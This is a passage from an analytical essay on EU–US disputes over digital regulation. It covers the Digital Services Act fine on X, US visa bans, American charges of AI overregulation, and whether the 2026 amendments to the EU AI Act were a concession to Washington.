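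The best evidence for Jordan's side predates Virkkunen. In August 2024 Breton wrote to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on X, and reminded him of his duties under the DSA. The Commission said it had not agreed to the timing or wording. Nobody fined X over the interview, but an official with power over the company had warned it about a political broadcast in another country, and the prospect of a DSA fine gives companies a reason to heed such warnings.

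#### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The committee's Republicans called it punishment "for defending free speech", in a post quoted in Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and other officials accused Europe of targeting American companies. Virkkunen denied that the fine had anything to do with censorship, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*.

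The decision supports her. The committee obtained it by subpoena and published it in January 2026, and Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, went through the three breaches:

- **The blue tick.** Twitter, as X used to be called, gave the mark to accounts whose identity it had checked. X sold it to subscribers, and its staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The Commission found that this deceived users. It accounts for €45 million of the fine.
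- **The advertising archive.** Users could not search it by an advertisement's content or by who had paid for it. X also made them wait three minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one.
- **Data for researchers.** X had rejected 95.8% of applications for access to public data as of May 2024.

None of these breaches involves a post that X refused to delete. X has promised to make the archive easier to search and to give eligible researchers free data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Both changes would make more information public. A board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points, which doesn't suggest hostility towards X.

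The committee's Republicans could reply that researchers use such data to find "misinformation" and then press for its removal. That is possible, but it concerns what others may do later. This fine did not cover the Commission's separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content and disinformation, which tests the censorship charge more directly.

The Commission did not publish its decision to fine X until May 2026, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). For almost four months, the only public copy was the one that the Commission's accusers had released, which made the fine harder to defend.

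X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The Department of Justice's public explanation, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), is mainly about who is liable and contains little about speech. The Commission had addressed its decision to Musk personally and to three companies in the chain of ownership, treating them as a single economic unit, a concept from competition law. The Justice Department objects that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders and extends EU jurisdiction to Americans outside it.

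This objection is serious because the DSA caps fines at a share of turnover, so a wider unit raises the cap. Regnier said that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If the EU lost on liability, that would not prove it had censored anyone.

#### Visa bans

Later in December 2025 the US government barred Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Rubio accused them of coercing American platforms into suppressing American views. The Commission condemned the bans.

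In an interview the following month, Virkkunen repeated that American companies in Europe must follow its rules, just as Asian and European companies must, according to Euronews. That is her reply to the discrimination charge, but it doesn't fit this case. Breton had held public office, but the four campaigners had no power to fine anybody. Washington penalised them for arguing that platforms should remove more content, which is political speech. Virkkunen could have made this point against the censorship charge.

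Jordan will lose his chairmanship in January 2027 because the Democrats won control of Congress in November. Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, expect this to give Europe potential partners on tech regulation. The administration controls the visa bans and the court case, so they don't depend on who runs the committee.

### Overregulation of AI

US Vice-President JD Vance made the charge of overregulation at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suspected that big companies ask for safety rules because the cost of compliance keeps smaller rivals out. On this view, legislators who act early have to guess at the harms, and wrong guesses slow Europe's growth.

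The administration made the argument at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Rozen and Whittington report in *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the ministers they "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Musk, speaking by video, said new things in the EU are "generally default illegal".

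Musk's description is wrong for most AI, since the AI Act imposes light duties or none on the great majority of systems. It fits high-risk systems a little better, because their makers must show that the systems meet the requirements before selling them.

Virkkunen, who was also in Chapel Hill, disputed the contrast between the two systems. "The differences are not so big", she told Axios (quoted in The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She said Europe regulates in advance, while in the United States similar protections often come through court cases. She also pointed to hundreds of state-level rules. But she accepted part of the charge, saying the EU should make things "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses (Axios' *EU tech chief*).

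#### Testing her answer on the same week

On 31 August the Commission had put ChatGPT, as a very large search engine, and the platforms Reddit and Roblox under the DSA's strictest duties. It gave all three four months to comply. On 1 September it sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. In the United States, Meta had just settled a lawsuit over children's safety by agreeing to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

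The settlement shows that American and European authorities worry about the same things. But it is rather weak evidence that they are converging on AI, because it concerns social media and so is closer to the DSA than to the AI Act.

The states sued over harm they believed children had already suffered, and the lawsuit took three years. The Commission had to prove only that enough people used ChatGPT, without showing that it had hurt anyone.

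The settlement also binds only Meta, while the DSA already applies to all the big platforms. Meta wanted its competitors to accept similar limits and negotiated a payment that depends on whether they do. By Echikson's account, it will pay about $12 billion if it acts alone and about $17 billion if others join.

Rules set in advance make every covered company pay for compliance, even those that would never have done harm. Lawsuits spare harmless companies that cost but can ruin the companies that lose. Echikson calls the settlement more onerous than European fines, so American companies may not find the American method cheaper. European officials also think the European method is more predictable. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for internal affairs, contrasted "one AI Act for 450 million people" with a patchwork of American state laws.

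However, speed and coverage on paper achieve little without enough staff. The Next Web counted 36 people in the Commission unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

Virkkunen had better evidence from the testing of new models. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework under which officials can examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI let them review its Astra model. She said the EU was working on its own framework for testing before release. Both governments evidently see a reason to examine powerful models early. But an American company can legally refuse the review, and the White House does not plan to publish its framework, whereas the AI Act requires testing and backs that requirement with fines.

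Virkkunen is right that the two sides have similar concerns and often reach similar results. They still differ on whether a company must act before anyone has sued it. The AI Act requires this, and that is the part of the law Vance and Kratsios object to.

#### The Carolina Principles

The ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill produced a text that Washington had promoted as an alternative to European regulation. All G20 members, which include the EU, reached consensus on it, according to the Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Kratsios told the delegates that countries signing up had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI.

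The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is much softer than that. It never mentions AI by name. Ministers "aim to" focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate". They also recognise each member's "respective legal frameworks" and want to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Kratsios said China also signed. China requires many public chatbots to register with the state, so the text can't rule out much regulation.

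The EU could therefore agree without contradicting the AI Act, which was already law. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also fit the principles fairly well, since no older law dealt with a single model that can write code, give medical advice and draft contracts.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are harder to reconcile with the principles, which say governments should fill gaps "rather than duplicating existing protections". Medical devices, for example, had detailed European safety rules long before the AI Act added its own. The principles are not enforceable, but the EU accepted them, so American negotiators can now quote them. European manufacturers were also complaining about duplication before the ministers met.

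## Whether the simplification of the AI Act was a concession to Washington

Virkkunen has insisted since April 2025 that the EU will not trade away its digital rules. That year the Commission dropped one AI law and proposed to postpone much of another. Critics think American pressure caused or at least contributed to these changes, but the Commission denies that it did either.

If American pressure caused the simplification, Europeans should have shown little interest in it before Trump took office, and the changes should match his officials' complaints. If pressure played no part, the changes should have European origins, and officials should have had no reason to discuss them with Washington. The idea that pressure was one cause among several is harder to test, because there would then be evidence of both European demands and American contacts. The best proof of American influence would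 be a draft that changed after an American request, but nobody has published one.

The general idea of simplification predates Trump's return. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report on European competitiveness that the EU's technology rules were holding back its own companies. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final law, traces the amendments to that report, to another by Enrico Letta, and to a call by EU leaders in October 2024 to act on both. On 8 November, three days after Trump won the election, the leaders asked for a "simplification revolution". But they meant paperwork in general, so their request doesn't explain why the Commission later chose the AI Act or went as far as it did.

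### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue for compensation. The AI Act, by contrast, tries to prevent harm. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris AI summit, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal.

Some commentators, including one quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, read the withdrawal of the AI liability directive as a sign of goodwill towards the new US administration. Virkkunen rejected this in an interview with the Financial Times. She said the Commission was dropping the directive to boost competitiveness by cutting red tape, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. In its work programme, the Commission gave a different reason, "No foreseeable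 agreement", as IAPP reported.

Vance's speech can hardly have caused a decision the Commission adopted the same day, because a work programme takes weeks to prepare. Earlier pressure might have, but the directive also lacked support in Europe. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, attributes the withdrawal to a lack of agreement among stakeholders and to calls for simpler digital regulation. The lack of agreement seems to have been real, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, reported that Virkkunen also "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal and that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was not fully invested in defending the proposal.

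Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, also blame a waning appetite for regulation in Brussels. They suggest looser rules might be meant to draw European companies into a new industrial policy, even if the changes look like deference to American companies.

The withdrawal may not have helped European companies much, though. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from Virkkunen's own centre-right group, said it "benefits only Big Tech", because smaller companies would now face 27 different national liability systems (Sifted). Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* makes the same argument at greater length. The CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, welcomed the decision. American companies therefore probably benefited, but Voss suspected industry lobbying, which is different from pressure from a government.

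### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The evidence of American government pressure is much better in the dispute over the code of practice. The code is voluntary and explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 interested parties.

Under the first two drafts, providers of the most powerful models would have had to assess and reduce large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The first draft also listed disinformation, and the second listed large-scale manipulation, such as interference in elections. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination and threats to democracy to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen that month to say they had never intended to make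 these checks optional. Fortune (2025) published the letter in full. Brando Benifei, its first signatory, said he thought the United States was applying pressure, but that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy Trump, "because it would never be enough".

The US government itself objected later, in April, when its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing adoption of the code in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) reports that the letter, which also went to several European governments, called the code excessively burdensome and criticised the AI Act more generally. *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes its complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act".

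American technology companies had been saying this for months, and Virkkunen had accepted part of the point before the letter arrived. In her February interview she promised that the code would not add reporting requirements to those in existing AI rules. She may have been trying to head off American criticism, or she may have agreed with it. The March draft also predates the letter, so the letter can't explain why the drafters made the checks on discrimination optional. Company lobbying is a more plausible explanation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covered a report in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory accused the companies of weakening the text. The CCIA replied that model providers made up only 5% of the groups involved.

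The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the code, but the final version was out by July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned, so if Washington aimed to stop them, it failed.

### The proposal of November 2025

Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act. The following week, in September 2025, Commission director Yvo Volman told members of Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", Kroet reports in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Volman's statement did not rule out a partial delay, which the Commission proposed two months later.

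The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the AI part of the digital omnibus, would postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The delay could be up to 16 months for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and up to a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission could start the rules earlier if it decided that standards or other compliance tools were ready. Companies would then have six months to comply for the listed areas and a year for products.

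| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
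| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

The proposal would also have extended concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones. It would have ended companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI, and instead required governments to encourage such training. Companies would no longer have had to register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The proposal kept the bans on practices such as social scoring and the substance of the high-risk requirements.

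The Commission estimated that the amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered them "technical in nature", although they included a delay to the law's heaviest duties.

### From the failed talks to the adopted law

Parliament and the Council already agreed on the new dates by the time they negotiated the final text, according to Conventus Law. They argued about machines, toys, medical devices and other products that already had their own safety rules. Parliament, with German support, wanted those rules to be the main ones for AI in some or all of these products. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, promised at the Hanover industrial fair on 19 April 2026 to push for exempting industrial AI where possible (Reuters, 2026). Four days later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected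 any weakening of the rules in this area.

Talks broke down on 28 April after 12 hours. *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, who said that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced chaos. When negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, Foo reported, critics said that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. Critics described both the breakdown and the deal as wins for Big Tech, so these claims do little to explain the law.

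The compromise removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the separate machinery regulation. Dell'Omodarme (2026) wrote in *Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the amendment* that the German position had prevailed. For other products, such as toys and lifts, the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements where existing safety law has similar ones.

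Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The law took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline for the high-risk rules (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

The negotiators made some of the Commission's changes stricter. They made the new dates fixed, kept a simpler form of registration and still required companies to support staff training. They also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Virkkunen said that people want "to be able to innovate and feel safe", and that the agreement allowed both (IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*).

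Besides the delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The new definition excludes, for example, AI that only assists users or improves performance. Some products will therefore be permanently exempt from the high-risk rules.

### Evidence of American influence

The best evidence of a concession is a senior EU official's remark that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to the AI Act and other digital laws while it prepared the simplification package. The Financial Times reported the remark in early November 2025, in an article reprinted as The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*. The article also said officials were wary of provoking the White House into retaliation.

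The Commission replied that it was fully behind the Act and had not yet decided on a delay, as quoted in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025). The reply did not address the contacts. Asked about American pressure, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU listens to concerns but it is not for a third country to decide, according to *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (Bloomberg, 2025).

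"Engaging" could mean that American officials asked for particular changes, or only that European officials told them what was coming. Virkkunen's statement that the AI Act was "not part of trade negotiations" could be true in either case. The claim that Washington played no part is harder to defend because, if the official was right, the Commission discussed its amendments with a government that had threatened in August to impose tariffs over digital rules.

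Ara, a Catalan newspaper, pointed out that the omnibus came months after Trump's threats. This timing is weak evidence of a concession, since almost anything the EU did in 2025 came after a threat from Trump. The Commission had been asking companies about simplification since April.

### European causes

Virkkunen gave her main reason for the delay at a technology conference in Lisbon, a week before the proposal. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details of how engineers should meet them to technical standards. She said the standards had to be ready a year before the rules applied and that "we don't have the standards yet" (Kroet, in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*). Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires.

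Virkkunen's explanation that the standards were missing fits the original proposal well. If the Commission had only wanted to please Washington, it would have had little reason to keep the power to start the rules early once the standards were ready. But missing standards don't explain why it wanted to drop registration or staff training, so for those changes she has to rely on the more general argument about competitiveness.

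European industry had asked for more. The chief executives of over 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, had called for a two-year delay. In October 2025 the German government sent Brussels a ten-page list of requests, described in heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The government wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems by one year, end the required assessment of those systems' effects on fundamental rights, and change the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

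The Commission gave Germany the delay it wanted but did not propose new criteria for the most powerful models, and it was still preparing guidance on the rights assessment. Changing the criteria could have helped American AI companies, and a large member state had just given the Commission political cover to do so. If the Commission was looking for concessions to offer Washington, it is surprising that it did not propose this change.

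American deregulation may still have influenced the simplification without any direct pressure from Washington. When the United States loosens its rules, European companies can complain more credibly that EU rules put them at a disadvantage. Virkkunen's argument about competitiveness depends partly on that comparison. A law simplified to compete with the United States can look much the same as one simplified to obey its government, although the motives differ.

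### Did the changes match Washington's complaints?

The simplification mostly did not address American objections. American officials complained most often and most publicly about the DSA and the DMA, and the omnibus left both laws unchanged. On AI, their most detailed known objections concerned general-purpose models. The omnibus kept the duties on providers of those models, and in September 2026 the Commission began using those duties to demand information from AI companies.

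The new law also gives the Commission's AI Office more responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. Many of these belong to American companies, which may prefer one regulator to 27, though it is not clear that the AI Office would be more lenient. The change also gives more decisions to the Commission, which Washington lobbies directly, so the Commission's independence in enforcement matters more.

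American chatbot makers benefit more clearly from the delay to the rule on marking AI-generated content. The draft seen by the Financial Times would have given providers already on the market a year to comply. The Commission's proposal gave them six months, and Parliament and the Council shortened this further, to 2 December 2026. They did not shorten the maximum delay the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems in listed areas.

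That longer delay helps all sellers of high-risk systems in Europe, including American makers of hiring software. But European manufacturers such as Siemens and Philips also gain a good deal from it, and the machinery exemption met a German demand. The digital omnibus would also change data protection and privacy law, where American platforms may have more to gain, so the AI Act changes alone don't show whether the whole package was a concession to Washington.

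American pressure was probably not the main cause of the AI Act's simplification. European governments and companies wanted the main changes for their own reasons, and the duties that Washington disliked most survived. Pressure may well have contributed, perhaps by making the Commission more willing to act on complaints it was already hearing. The "engaging" remark supports that possibility, but it isn't evidence that any particular provision changed because Washington asked.

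The amendments did not end US pressure either. The EU published them on 24 July 2026, the day Trump threatened a trade investigation over the Google fine. They may still have been a concession, but Benifei's prediction that a concession would never be enough seems sound.

### Weaker protection and the case for reform

Many critics care less about the motive for the changes than about their effect. In November 2025 Michael O'Flaherty, the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU), warned against discarding the core protections and making life "more risky for us". In April 2026 more than 40 organisations told Parliament that the changes would weaken safeguards for biometric identification, AI in schools and medical AI, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator,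 warned that moving AI rules into separate product laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

The delay reduces protection until the requirements apply, although the Commission had said that its proposal would not lower protection, because the requirements themselves stayed the same. Someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejects in early 2027, for example, will not have the safeguards that the Act would have provided under the old timetable. The effect can outlast the delay, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their makers change them significantly.

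Industry, by contrast, complained that the changes didn't go far enough. The chief executives had asked for a two-year delay and got at most 16 months. During the negotiations the German machinery association VDMA said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution, which might create even more confusion.

Zach Meyers, who studies EU digital regulation, argues that the EU should reform its rules for the sake of its own competitiveness and keep digital policy out of trade talks.
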